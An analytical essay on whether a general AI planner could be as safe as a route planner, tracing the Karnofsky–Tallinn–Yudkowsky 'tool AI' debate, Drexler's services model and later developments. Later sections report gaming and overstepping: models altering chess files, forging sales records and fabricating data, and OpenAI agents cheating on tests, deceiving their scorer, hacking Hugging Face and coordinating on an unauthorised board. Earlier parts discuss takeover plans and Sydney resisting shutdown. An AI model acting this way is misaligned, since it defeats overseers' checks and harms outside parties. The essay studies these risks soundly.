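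The proposal depends on people being able to recognise a destructive policy by reading it and asking questions about it. Drivers can usually judge a route because they already understand roads and driving. The mayor could probably judge a rush-hour charge too, but a plan that relied on unfamiliar science would be much harder to check.

### The danger from the user

In the emails he and Tallinn published, Karnofsky called an early version of the Google Maps AGI "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone connecting it to a machine with a goal of its own. He wrote that it would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user, but safe with a user who had good intentions and was willing to accept checks and balances from other people.

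He described what he would do as an unscrupulous owner. He would ask for a plan to take over the world, and if the plan was too slow or uncertain, he would have the program improve its prediction function and try again. Above all, he would avoid letting the AGI rewrite itself and act on its own, and he would not trust any research that was supposed to keep it friendly. He expected the first reckless person with such a program to win, because the program could quickly design superweapons and stop anyone else from building a rival.

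Karnofsky used this to argue that the institute was working on the wrong problem. He reasoned that an owner who ignored ordinary caution would also ignore the institute's theory, so in 2012 he recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. The concession also limits the comparison with Google Maps, because a malicious driver gets a route from Google Maps, while a malicious user of the general planner could get a plan for a coup. Tallinn agreed that the risk of misuse would make the program unsafe, and he grouped the program with other threats to humanity, such as out-of-control nanotechnology or biotechnology.

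### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky later became much less confident in the argument. In 2012 he had noticed that few people with relevant expertise shared the institute's concerns, and he suspected that they had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain. Karnofsky (2016) recalled in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, he saw no AI researchers criticise it with an argument like his. He concluded that the experts had mostly not thought about the question, and that his distinction might not matter much.

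He gave his technical reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He thought that with reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. One likely reason is that such a system can learn to act directly on what it observes, without producing a list of scored options that programmers could print. He also thought that reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its results. He had known about both possibilities in 2012 but considered them unlikely.

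Karnofsky still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible. His challenge to the institute holds up better after this change than his prediction does. Neural networks that nobody can read resemble the emulated mind he had treated as an exception. It is hard to write a safe utility function into them, and hard to separate their calculation from action. He went from doubting the value of work on AI risk to advocating it, and later joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), an interview recorded that July, he argued that a leading AI company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt.

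### Drexler's many services

Drexler (2019) makes the strongest later version of the case in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Karnofsky had imagined one program that could plan for any goal. Drexler describes a growing collection of AI services that each perform some task, such as translation or image recognition. The collection becomes general because one of its services is developing new services. A new kind of request is met by building a new system, so no single system has to do everything. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

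Drexler uses translation to show how a service can be extremely capable and still have a bounded task. The system receives text, produces a translation, and the task ends. Deep knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry could make the translations better, but if developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use that knowledge only to translate. Its objective ranks pieces of text, just as a route planner's objective ranks routes, and neither has to rank future states of the world.

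This answers the worry about self-improvement more fully. Developers already use software to search for better network designs and training methods, and Drexler expects AI to take over more and more of the work of AI research. Progress could then speed up a great deal, with each advance helping to produce the next, but it would happen in the development process. A finished translator would not need to rewrite itself, and developers could test it extensively before releasing it.

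Drexler also responds to both technical developments that had troubled Karnofsky. He accepts that neural networks may remain opaque, but argues that people can understand and control a system made of opaque parts if they know what each part is for and limit the information and resources it receives. He also argues that the rewards in reinforcement learning are part of the training process, and that the trained system need not seek them or be an agent at all, but can be a component with a limited job.

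On this model, the mayor's question might go to one service that forecasts traffic, another that drafts proposals, and a competing service that looks for flaws in the drafts. No single prediction function would have to handle the whole question, which partly answers Tallinn's complaint about the rug. Drexler adds that a system that optimises for results alone has a reason to manipulate its client's decisions, but a system that looks for the action that would have the best results if the client took it does not. He warns, however, that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

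Karnofsky mostly relied on people's caution to keep them from turning a tool into an agent. Drexler adds an argument about competition. Machines may well take over fast decisions, such as how to carry out a plan from moment to moment. But in strategic planning, quality matters more than speed, and a system that could make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. He expects senior decision makers to keep the final choice. This seems plausible for a mayor with months to decide, but it is less reassuring where important decisions must be made quickly.

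Drexler's slides describe the model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so he does not claim that developers will inevitably follow it. He regards agents as one kind of product that the services could build, and acknowledges that the services could help people develop dangerous agents. The services could also empower bad actors, as Karnofsky had feared of the Google Maps AGI. Drexler thinks that problems with what advanced AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable, which makes it more important to ask how people will use them. He leaves open whether a collection of bounded services could begin to behave like an agent, and calls for further study of how to prevent it.

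## The case that the likeness holds only for narrow planners

Tallinn and Yudkowsky made most of the case that Google Maps is harmless because it is narrow, which would make it poor evidence about a general planner. Karnofsky wanted a single program to be both general and harmless, but Tallinn doubted that one program could be both. In Drexler's model, each service can stay about as narrow as a route planner, and only the collection of services is general.

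### Tallinn's dilemma

On 25 May 2011, in the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn asked whether the Google Maps AGI would have to contain a complete oracle. If an oracle could answer questions that the planner could not, the planner would predict badly wherever the outcome depended on the answers. The mayor who wants shorter commutes would run into this problem, because whether a rush-hour charge works better than extra buses depends on how employers, shopkeepers and voters react. A program that can't predict their reactions can't reliably rank the two plans.

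Karnofsky, who classed the program as an oracle anyway, answered the next day that it could easily be intelligent enough to design all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, yet unable to improve its own prediction algorithm. Tallinn replied that the Google Maps AGI was either a narrow AI or an oracle in disguise. If it was a narrow AI, it was safe only because it fell well below human level in some crucial respect, such as programming or predicting people. If it was an oracle, it seemed safe only because he and Karnofsky were picturing it at work in a narrow domain. Karnofsky's answers made Tallinn suspect that it was a narrow AI.

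On 13 June, Tallinn said that a planner worse than people at some tasks could not predict what individuals would do when performing them, and that rivals could attack its owners in the areas it did not understand. He also doubted that predicting a world full of intelligent agents was any easier than programming. He knew lots of people, himself included, who were good at programming and bad at prediction.

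Karnofsky replied two days later that the program need not be narrow. Being unable to improve on the human method of prediction would not put it below human level, since people can't do that either. Being unable to predict individuals might not put it below human level either, because people are far more intelligent than insects and still can't say exactly what a given insect will do. And if the program could usefully rewrite itself, its owner could choose not to ask it to.

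Tallinn conceded the point about the definition, and from 21 June he assumed that the Google Maps AGI could beat the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming itself. This resolved the first half of the dilemma for Karnofsky but made the second half harder to answer. A program with those abilities would evaluate rewriting itself, or writing another AGI, as a possible step towards its answer, and Tallinn asked what would stop it from doing so. Karnofsky replied that the program might suggest such things, but that he saw no function in his pseudocode that could carry them out.

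The mayor's example shows how easily the choice of case can make a general planner seem safe. Her program compared three actions, none of them alarming. Karnofsky's pseudocode goes through all possible actions, which in any real town would include bribing the council and shutting the factories across the river so that nobody has to commute to them.

### The four unexplained components

Yudkowsky went through the same pseudocode in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* and found four components whose workings Karnofsky had not explained. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find a good plan without trying every possible plan, and explain that plan to the user. Yudkowsky called these components "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet said how they worked. Google Maps does all four, but roads are an unusually convenient subject, and people have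 done most of the work in advance.

A driver can easily tell a route planner what they want, because they only have to type in a destination and engineers have already decided what to minimise. The mayor's request for "shorter average commutes" leaves far more unspecified. The average would fall if the people with the longest journeys lost their jobs, but the mayor would not think to rule that out, because a human adviser would not need to be told. The program also has to connect her words to its own model of the world. In a route planner, the Station is an entry in a table, so the objective can refer to it directly, but a planner that has built its own model may have no labelled entry for the mayor, her town or a commute.

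Prediction on a road map takes just as little computation, because the planner only adds up stored travel times. In the simple version, nothing on the map reacts to the plan, whereas nearly everything in the mayor's town does. Karnofsky hoped that researchers could copy the way people predict, but Yudkowsky doubted that people have a single method to copy.

The difficulty of finding plans is easier to state exactly. A* can skip part of the map because it has an estimate of the cost still to come. If that is too slow, programmers can use a version called weighted A*, which ranks partial routes by

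*f*(*p*) = cost(*p*) + *w* · *h*(*p*), with *w* greater than 1.

The search then heads more directly for the destination and may miss the best route. But if *h* never overestimates the remaining time, the route it finds takes at most *w* times as long as the best one. With *w* = 1.5, if the best route takes 8 minutes, the search will find one that takes no more than 12.

Most problems have no such estimate. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check exactly what a sequence of turns does to the cube, but there is no perfect measure of how far a scrambled cube is from being solved. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 turns, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A half-finished plan for a town's traffic is harder to measure than a half-solved cube. A general planner will therefore return a good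 plan rather than the best one, and which good plan it returns will depend on what its search finds easy to invent as well as on the objective. Someone who has checked only the objective does not know what kind of plan to expect. (Nick Bostrom later argued that a powerful enough search could be dangerous in itself.)

The cube also counts against the idea of copying human prediction. Nobody solves it in 20 turns by thinking the way people naturally do. People found such short solutions by studying the structure of the problem and writing a program that searches differently from a brain. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner able to improve on humanity's solutions would need to do original computer science and write its own code. If so, Tallinn was right to treat programming as a crucial ability, because any planner that wasn't narrow could write programs that nobody had reviewed.

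### Explaining a plan to the person who asked

A line on a map and a travel time are enough to explain a route planner's recommendation. No comparable explanation existed for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue, because the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a numerical rating of the position. Yudkowsky also imagined a planner that recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer. People could not check for themselves that the protein would fold as the planner predicted.

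Designers could require plans that the user can understand, but a program that chooses explanations by how well the user will understand them has to model the user, which a route planner never does. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a LessWrong reader, Viliam_Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports, with near certainty, that he will soon die of it. He kills himself in despair, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the report accurate about his death. If designers score explanations by how well things turn out instead of by accuracy, the program may tell the user something false to get him to do what it rates as good.

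Karnofsky's proposal avoids both problems by having a fixed algorithm write the report, with no score attached to the reader's reaction. Yudkowsky replied, in the comments under his post, that such an algorithm must still select which effects to mention. For example, a plan might free up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections, and a program that has no information about how much people value music may leave that out. Listing every consequence would not help, because each action has far too many for anyone to read. The designers of a route planner could decide once to report time, distance and tolls. But a general planner needs information about what its user cares about to write an honest summary, and it needs the same information to understand the request.

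Yudkowsky wrote that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is "in the end, just more English". He thought that building a safe planner would take nearly the same skills as building a safe agent, because the two would be much more alike on the inside than on the outside. This is a strong reply to Karnofsky's claim that a tool would make the institute's work irrelevant, but a weaker argument that tools are dangerous. An unexplained component might be harmless, and Yudkowsky did not call any particular failure certain. He also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely how much safety people gain by approving an AI's suggestions before anyone acts on them.

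### Arguing by comparison

Yudkowsky objected to the way Karnofsky argued as well as to his conclusion. He complained of "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favourite category for advanced AI and predicts that AI will behave like everything else in it. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the farming and industrial revolutions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with technologies that improve exponentially to everyone's benefit. Yudkowsky preferred his conversations with Bostrom, who looked more favourably on oracles than he did. They would take a specific design and try to work out what it would do.

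He gave three signs of the fault: everyone favours a different category, the new thing differs from the old examples more than they differ from one another, and the speaker uses the category to shut down further discussion. A commenter objected that refusing all such comparisons is also a way to win the argument, since it lets a person ignore how similar things have behaved.

The first two signs fit the Google Maps analogy. Karnofsky's other examples included Siri and the chess program Rybka, and a planner that could handle any goal would differ from all of them more than they differ from each other. The third sign fits badly, because Karnofsky had written out pseudocode and repeatedly asked for reasons why an AGI would have to work differently. Yudkowsky also relied on comparisons, including the one with the Netflix Prize winner. His objection shows that we can't infer from Google Maps what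 a general planner would be like, but it doesn't show that the two would differ in any particular way.

More specifically, he claimed that programmers do not get AI by generalising ordinary software. He wrote that someone who starts with a route program and extends it to plan more and more kinds of things is "doomed", and that experienced people know it. A route program contains its author's solution to one problem, while an AI has to work out solutions for itself. If he was right, a general planner would not be an extended route planner, and the route planner's safety would be no reason to expect the general planner to be safe.

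Karnofsky found it plausible that AGI would need a different approach from normal software, but he did not see why developers would have to stop making software usable through interfaces, as they had done with Google Maps. He asked for detailed examples of algorithms where this approach had failed and something closer to advance proof was necessary. One commenter offered cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. Another pointed out that encryption can fail even after a hundred people have checked the proof, because a real computer takes measurable time and gives off heat, and an attacker can use either to recover the key. Trial and error is therefore too risky for cryptography, and proof alone is not enough.

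Interfaces have made many opaque calculations useful, and Karnofsky was right that nobody needs to read the calculations themselves. But drivers can also test a route by driving it, viewers can test a film recommendation by watching the film, and a laboratory could test the cancer protein. Interfaces help much less with a plan that people can try only once, or one whose important effects they would not know to ask about.

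Yudkowsky added that an interface has to leave most things out. A person could understand each memory allocation inside an operating system, but they happen so fast that another program has to pick out the significant ones, and the person then depends on that program's criteria. He intended to keep parts of his own AI understandable and expected this to be perhaps 30 percent of the total difficulty, and possibly the reason the whole plan would fail. Karnofsky later moved towards this view, as he explained for Open Philanthropy.

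### The predictions in hindsight

Yudkowsky was right that general AI did not grow out of route software. In the talk *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, the policy researcher Helen Toner places today's reasoning models and agents on the same branch of AI development as GPT-1, the text-predicting network that OpenAI released in 2018, though developers have since made many changes to the design and data. When Google wanted Maps to handle open-ended requests, it added the language model Gemini.

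Karnofsky's account of how AGI would arrive did not hold up. In May 2011 he thought that trial and error could not produce it without a near-perfect simulation of the world, so its builders would first have to understand and formalise general intelligence. Developers instead trained networks on enormous amounts of human writing. He also expected specialised systems, such as a "philosopher AI" that could do only philosophy, to transform research before anything general appeared. But the same general models write philosophy, code and travel itineraries.

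In April 2023, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum who had been right. JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI was much more general than supporters of tool AI would have predicted but also "extremely non-agentic". He had expected a system that could pass the American law school entrance exam to show far more initiative. Yet the evaluation group ARC Evals had to coax GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, into doing things that even a rudimentary agent should have done. Addison was tempted to call it a draw, but after rereading Karnofsky he thought the narrower claim, that AI need not be an agent, had predicted the world of 2023 quite well.

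Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed, arguing that language models predict what people write, and people are agents. Users of Microsoft's chatbot had met a persona called Sydney that tried to talk them out of shutting it down. Another participant, RobertM, thought the distinction hardly mattered for safety, since a system that makes better plans than people for changing the world is aiming at something whether or not it can act. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thought developers were clearly moving toward agents. He said he would consider himself very wrong if, in five years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions on their own or to keep learning as they worked. He made an exception for the case where this happened because people had coordinated to slow down.

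West asked the same question on LessWrong in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, and the replies dealt with the first of Yudkowsky's four components. In 2017 Nate Soares, then head of the institute, had used the task of filling a cauldron to show how hard it is to give a machine a common-sense goal. A machine that maximises the probability of a full cauldron may flood the room to make sure. One commenter thought a robot controlled by a language model would simply fill the cauldron, and stop if asked. If the difficulty lay in conveying ordinary wishes, GPT-4 should already have been making crude, overly literal mistakes, but it mostly did not. Another commenter attributed this to GPT-4's training, since a system that learns to imitate human writing also learns what people mean by their requests.

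This weakens the critics' case on one component. But a system can understand a request without reliably following it, and the first commenter accepted that worries about deception and power-seeking remained. Opacity also became a worse problem than it had been for Karnofsky's 2012 examples.

Addison's description soon stopped fitting. By September 2025, Willison (2025) observed in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, programmers had largely agreed that "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and "tools" here are programs that the model can operate, such as a web search, almost the reverse of what Karnofsky meant by "tool". Tallinn had described something very similar in May 2011, when he suggested that anyone could turn the Google Maps AGI into an agent by adding a "main loop" that kept consulting the predictor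 to maximise some quantity. Karnofsky thought that was probably right. The agents that people now build take their goals in ordinary language instead of from a formula, but they use the loop that Tallinn predicted. In February 2026, Willison (2026) noted that "Claw" was becoming the name for a category of personal agents that usually run on their owners' machines, carry out instructions and schedule tasks.

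The loop supports Karnofsky's claim that the calculation is separable from the action, because developers can use the same language model to answer questions or to run an agent. But he was wrong about what people would do with that choice. In his 2012 essay, he counted on them to be cautious. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that many AI developers do not want to slow down at all, some because they don't believe in the risks and others perhaps because they accept them. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued that agents would win because they are more useful.

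By July 2026, well before Kokotajlo's five years were up, agents were taking long series of actions without human involvement. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a podcast episode recorded that month, describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. After the recording, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents could act, so the hack does not show that a planner that can only report would be dangerous in the same way.

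Agents' abilities are still uneven, and according to the same episode, models struggle with complex real-world tasks. The first half of Tallinn's dilemma could therefore still apply. If a café's AI manager has done no harm so far, that may be because it is still worse than a person at running a café.

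## A narrow plan space

A route planner can only output routes along mapped roads. Wrong travel times can make it return a slow route, but no error in the numbers will make it suggest bribing the council, because its graph contains only roads. An AI that manages a café can go wrong in far more ways, because its plans can include anything it can write in an email or an order form.

A route planner is safe even with a huge number of plans to choose from, because all of them are drives. In a city with a grid of streets, a driver whose destination lies 20 blocks east and 20 blocks north can choose among 137,846,528,820 routes without once driving away from it. Calling this plan space "narrow" is therefore slightly misleading, because the word suggests that there are few plans.

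### Size and kind

Chess has an even larger plan space. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so two players who make 40 moves each can play roughly 30<sup>80</sup> different games, a number with 119 digits. Every game consists only of pieces moving on 64 squares, so a chess engine, a program that searches for good moves, can sacrifice its queen but can't distract its opponent or unplug the other computer.

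A tiny plan space can be much more dangerous. Suppose a program at a chemical plant can only keep a valve shut or empty a tank into the river. Anyone can read both options in a few seconds, but the second would be a disaster.

To put this generally, let *P* be the plan space, harm(*p*) the damage from carrying out plan *p*, and *p*\* the plan that the planner returns. Then

harm(*p*\*) ≤ max<sub>*p* ∈ *P*</sub> harm(*p*).

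The planner can't return anything worse than the worst plan available to it, however badly its designers specified the objective and however powerful the search is. Adding a billion harmless plans doesn't raise this limit on harm, but adding one catastrophic plan does. The kind of plan therefore matters more than the number of plans, which mainly affects how long the search takes and whether a person could read all the options.

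A route planner can do some harm, but not much, because every plan it produces is only a drive. A route can lead onto a flooded road or help a burglar reach a house. If an app sends thousands of drivers down one residential street, the harm adds up, even though no single route looks harmful.

The limit is useful only if someone knows what the plan space contains. The programmers of a route planner or a chess engine know, because they wrote the rule that generates the plans. A general planner accepts almost any goal, so its plan space will include terrible plans unless something excludes them. Karnofsky's pseudocode goes through "all possible actions", which excludes nothing, so a planner of that sort can't have the route planner's guarantee. It might still be safe in practice if it seldom returned a bad plan.

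### Wentworth's list of plans

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that hard problems will usually result in bad plans. His argument appears in Raemon's *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong dialogue that paraphrases a real conversation between the two. They had been discussing why Yudkowsky could not get a similar point across to the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a long debate.

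Wentworth starts with a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Money, laboratories, computers and influence help with nearly any large project, so most of the plans near the top involve acquiring them. Most also involve what he calls consequentialism, which here means working backwards from a desired outcome to the actions that would bring it about. This simple method works for many goals, so effective plans tend to use it.

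Next, he argues that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people. The goal "get more resources" can be specified briefly, but human values are complicated, so a plan that respects all of them has to meet many more conditions. Most plans that succeed in getting resources will therefore violate some of those values.

So far Wentworth has only described a list of plans, and nobody has chosen one or carried it out. He thinks the problem is finding a good plan on the list, rather than what an AI will decide to do. An oracle that only prints a plan has to search the same list as an agent, so taking away its ability to act does not make the search any easier.

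Karnofsky's users would read the plans and reject the bad ones. Raemon replies that people may be unable to tell which plans are bad, and that they may have to read a great many before they reach a good one. For example, suppose a plan must meet 30 independent conditions to be acceptable, and half of the plans that work meet each condition. Then about one working plan in a billion meets all 30, and someone who reads 100 working plans has roughly one chance in eleven million of finding an acceptable one. Raemon also worries that training the oracle to output only reasonable-looking plans could select for plans that hide their flaws.

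Those numbers are invented, and they assume that a planner draws plans from the list at random, which is probably false. A language model has learned from what people write, so when asked to cure cancer, it will first suggest things that people would, such as more clinical trials. Counting all possible plans is a poor way to predict which ones such a model will propose. Wentworth's argument applies better to a planner that searches hard for the highest-scoring plan, because it may pass over familiar suggestions when something stranger scores better.

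### Ngo's substitution

Ngo replied in the comments by keeping the argument and changing the task. He proposed nine versions:

- A: win a chess game against a grandmaster
- B: write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- C: solve the Riemann hypothesis
- D: found a billion-dollar company
- E: cure cancer
- F: found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- G: take over the United States
- H: solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI pursue the goals people intend
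- I: take over the galaxy

Wentworth's reasoning has the same structure in every version. In principle, one could list all the plans that would beat a grandmaster, and some would involve kidnapping. Yet chess programs beat grandmasters without hurting anyone, so Ngo thought the argument clearly failed for A. He thought it very likely failed for B and guessed that it also failed for C. For the sake of discussion, he accepted that it worked for I. He then asked why curing cancer would produce a dangerous agent when winning at chess did not.

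One commenter suggested that safety depends mostly on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the rest of the world. Chess is easy for a computer and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis seems hard but is also isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and involves customers, rivals and governments. Ngo agreed that this made sense but asked why the line fell at that level of difficulty rather than at half or twice that level.

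Another commenter attributed the safety of chess programs to their narrow plan space. Programmers can describe every legal move, so they can confine the search to legal moves. A person who had to beat a champion by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, rather than learn chess. For a harder version of the task, the person would acquire resources. Someone else imagined an oracle that could recommend any action. It might tell its user to ask the grandmaster about his recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would take this as a threat to reveal an affair, so he would deliberately lose.

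These replies explain why A is safe, but they change the task as well as the planner. "Play good moves" and "make sure that the grandmaster loses" are different requests, and only the second gives a planner any reason to consider Madrid. Ngo asked whether *some* system could do each task safely. He accepted that an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would be dangerous even at chess, but said this was irrelevant to what the first system able to cure cancer would be like.

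Ngo's hope rested on comparative advantage. He thought an AI that made major scientific discoveries might be much better at science than at taking over the world, whereas evolution had shaped people to pursue their goals in the world, with the ability to prove theorems as a by-product. He did not expect such an AI to be narrow by the standards of the time, and he admitted that the difference would stop helping once systems became capable enough to take over easily anyway. Yudkowsky, as Ngo understood him, thought that intelligence and agency were too closely linked for the difference to be useful.

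### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude, the company's AI model, completed task C. Alpöge released their proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

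Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes much of the note in which Alpöge announced the result. Alpöge had been combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. By his account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out that a sum of length *X* needed a chain of √*X* transformations.

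Unlike a chess engine, Claude is a general language model that also writes software and directs other copies of itself. In August, it had worked on the hypothesis with much less guidance. It failed, but produced a lesser result that Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of the request. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reports that during that attempt Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and delegated the checking to 60 other Claudes. The people in charge did little more than encourage it.

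The proof supports Ngo's guess about C. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI agent that, when asked to prove this hypothesis, converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Nobody has reported that Claude tried to acquire any extra computing hardware. Any version of Wentworth's argument in which difficulty alone makes a task dangerous now looks weaker, because few tasks had seemed harder. The proof doesn't weaken the version that also requires the task to be entangled with the world.

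However, Claude had little reason to seek resources, because Anthropic supplied the computers and Alpöge supplied the starting ideas. A commenter on Raemon's dialogue had remarked that people, too, just solve a problem when they already have enough resources and can see how. Bostrom's agent was also far more powerful than Claude, so Claude's restraint is only weak evidence about what such an agent would do.

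The result also does not show that a narrow system can do hard things. A proof is a harmless kind of output, but the system that produced it can output almost anything that people can write. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected the methods to generalise to anything that one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems in those subjects and still struggle to plan a wedding, which would be close to the uneven ability that Ngo hoped for.

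### General models told to win

A chess engine and a general model can receive the same task but have very different plan spaces. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told general language models to beat a chess engine, and some of the models altered the game's files instead of playing better moves. The engine could only consider chess moves, while the models could also edit the file that stored the board position. This is a milder form of the Madrid plan, and the models didn't need superhuman search to find it because their plan space included it.

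One game is limited evidence, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for the same behaviour in eight other settings, five of which did not involve coding. It counted a model as gaming its task if the model did something that scored well but that its developers or users had not intended. In the sales setting, genuine sales fall short of the model's quota on the last day of the quarter, and the model can meet the quota by recording an invalid sale. In the data-entry setting, one of the task files is empty, and the model learns that a program will check only that every answer is present and in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

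Every leading model they tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are now old, but the comparison between training methods is still informative. The researchers compared four pairs of models in which developers had made the second by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In each pair, the second model gamed its tasks 32 to 170 percent more often. On average, the rate quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43 percent in the others, possibly because much of the training consisted of coding.

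This bears on the weak point in Wentworth's argument. A model that has only imitated human writing will mostly propose what people would propose. Rewarding it for results, whatever the means, seems to make it more likely to use options its designers overlooked. Part of the increase may reflect ability rather than inclination, since some earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to game anything. In those cases they were safe because they weren't capable enough, which is also why Tallinn suspected the Google Maps AGI would be safe.

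Two of the eight settings were multiple-choice questions, which have tiny plan spaces. In one, the model read that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This setting had one of the three highest average rates of gaming. A small plan space evidently does not stop a model from choosing badly, but it limits the damage, in this case to a wrong answer.

The researchers tried letting a model give up on a task it could not do, and telling it not to exploit a particular feature of its environment. Both instructions substantially reduced gaming, but neither eliminated it. An instruction leaves the forbidden plan in the plan space and relies on the model not to choose it. A route planner needs no such instruction, because forging sales records is not among the plans it can consider.

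The most serious case so far happened outside any experiment on gaming, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests and tried to trick the automated system that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face as part of their effort to learn how to exploit that system. OpenAI invited METR, a research nonprofit, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board.

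OpenAI had given these agents a bounded task, but their plans extended to another company's computers. The case fits Wentworth's picture well, since a hard request led to plans for gaining access and information that nobody had offered, though we can't tell from it how often this happens.

### Restricting what a capable planner can output

Google has widened the plan space of its own app. In November 2025 it announced that Gemini would become a conversational companion inside Google Maps, able to name a landmark at a turn instead of giving a distance. Liedtke (2025), in *Google Maps, now brought to you with an AI conversational companion*, notes that such chatbots sometimes make things up, and that Google promised safeguards to prevent Maps from accidentally sending drivers down the wrong road. Google also said that Gemini would draw all its information from the roughly 250 million places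 in the Maps database. The route search can only return roads in its graph, so it never needed a safeguard against inventing them. Google has to add one for Gemini because the chatbot's sentences can mention roads that aren't in the graph.

Developers who want to keep the limit in a more capable system could accept only outputs that a simple program can check. A commenter on Raemon's dialogue argued that chess and mathematics are safe because it is easy to verify that an output is a chess move or a step in a proof, and that no such output leads to catastrophe. The commenter thought that in harder domains people should use only plans they can check without carrying them out.

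The Riemann proof went through a check of this sort. Alpöge released it as a 17-million-line library in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. Lean files are programs, so in principle they could contain malicious code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, avoided this risk by exporting the proof to a form that could not run anything. Several independent programs then checked the export, so nobody had to trust Claude or know how it worked. Two of those programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

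A drawback of the format is that people learn that the theorem is true without learning why. Alpöge warned that his own explanation of Claude's part "might make zero sense". He admits in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". The method also relies on people to check that the statement at the top of the file is the right one, since Lean confirms only that the argument proves it. That check was feasible here because experts had already written the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib and vetted it.

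The mayor who wants shorter commutes has no equivalent of Lean. Her programmers could still give the planner a form to fill in, with spaces for bus routes, timetables and road charges. It could then no longer suggest shutting the factories across the river. But it also couldn't suggest that the factories start their shifts an hour apart, which might work better than any number of buses. If *Q* is the part of the plan space that the form allows and *U* measures how good a plan is for the mayor, then

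max<sub>*p* ∈ *Q*</sub> *U*(*p*) ≤ max<sub>*p* ∈ *P*</sub> *U*(*p*).

Narrowing the plan space can reduce both the maximum possible harm and the maximum possible benefit. How much the mayor loses depends on whether her programmers thought of the right boxes. One reason to want a general planner is to get ideas nobody thought of.

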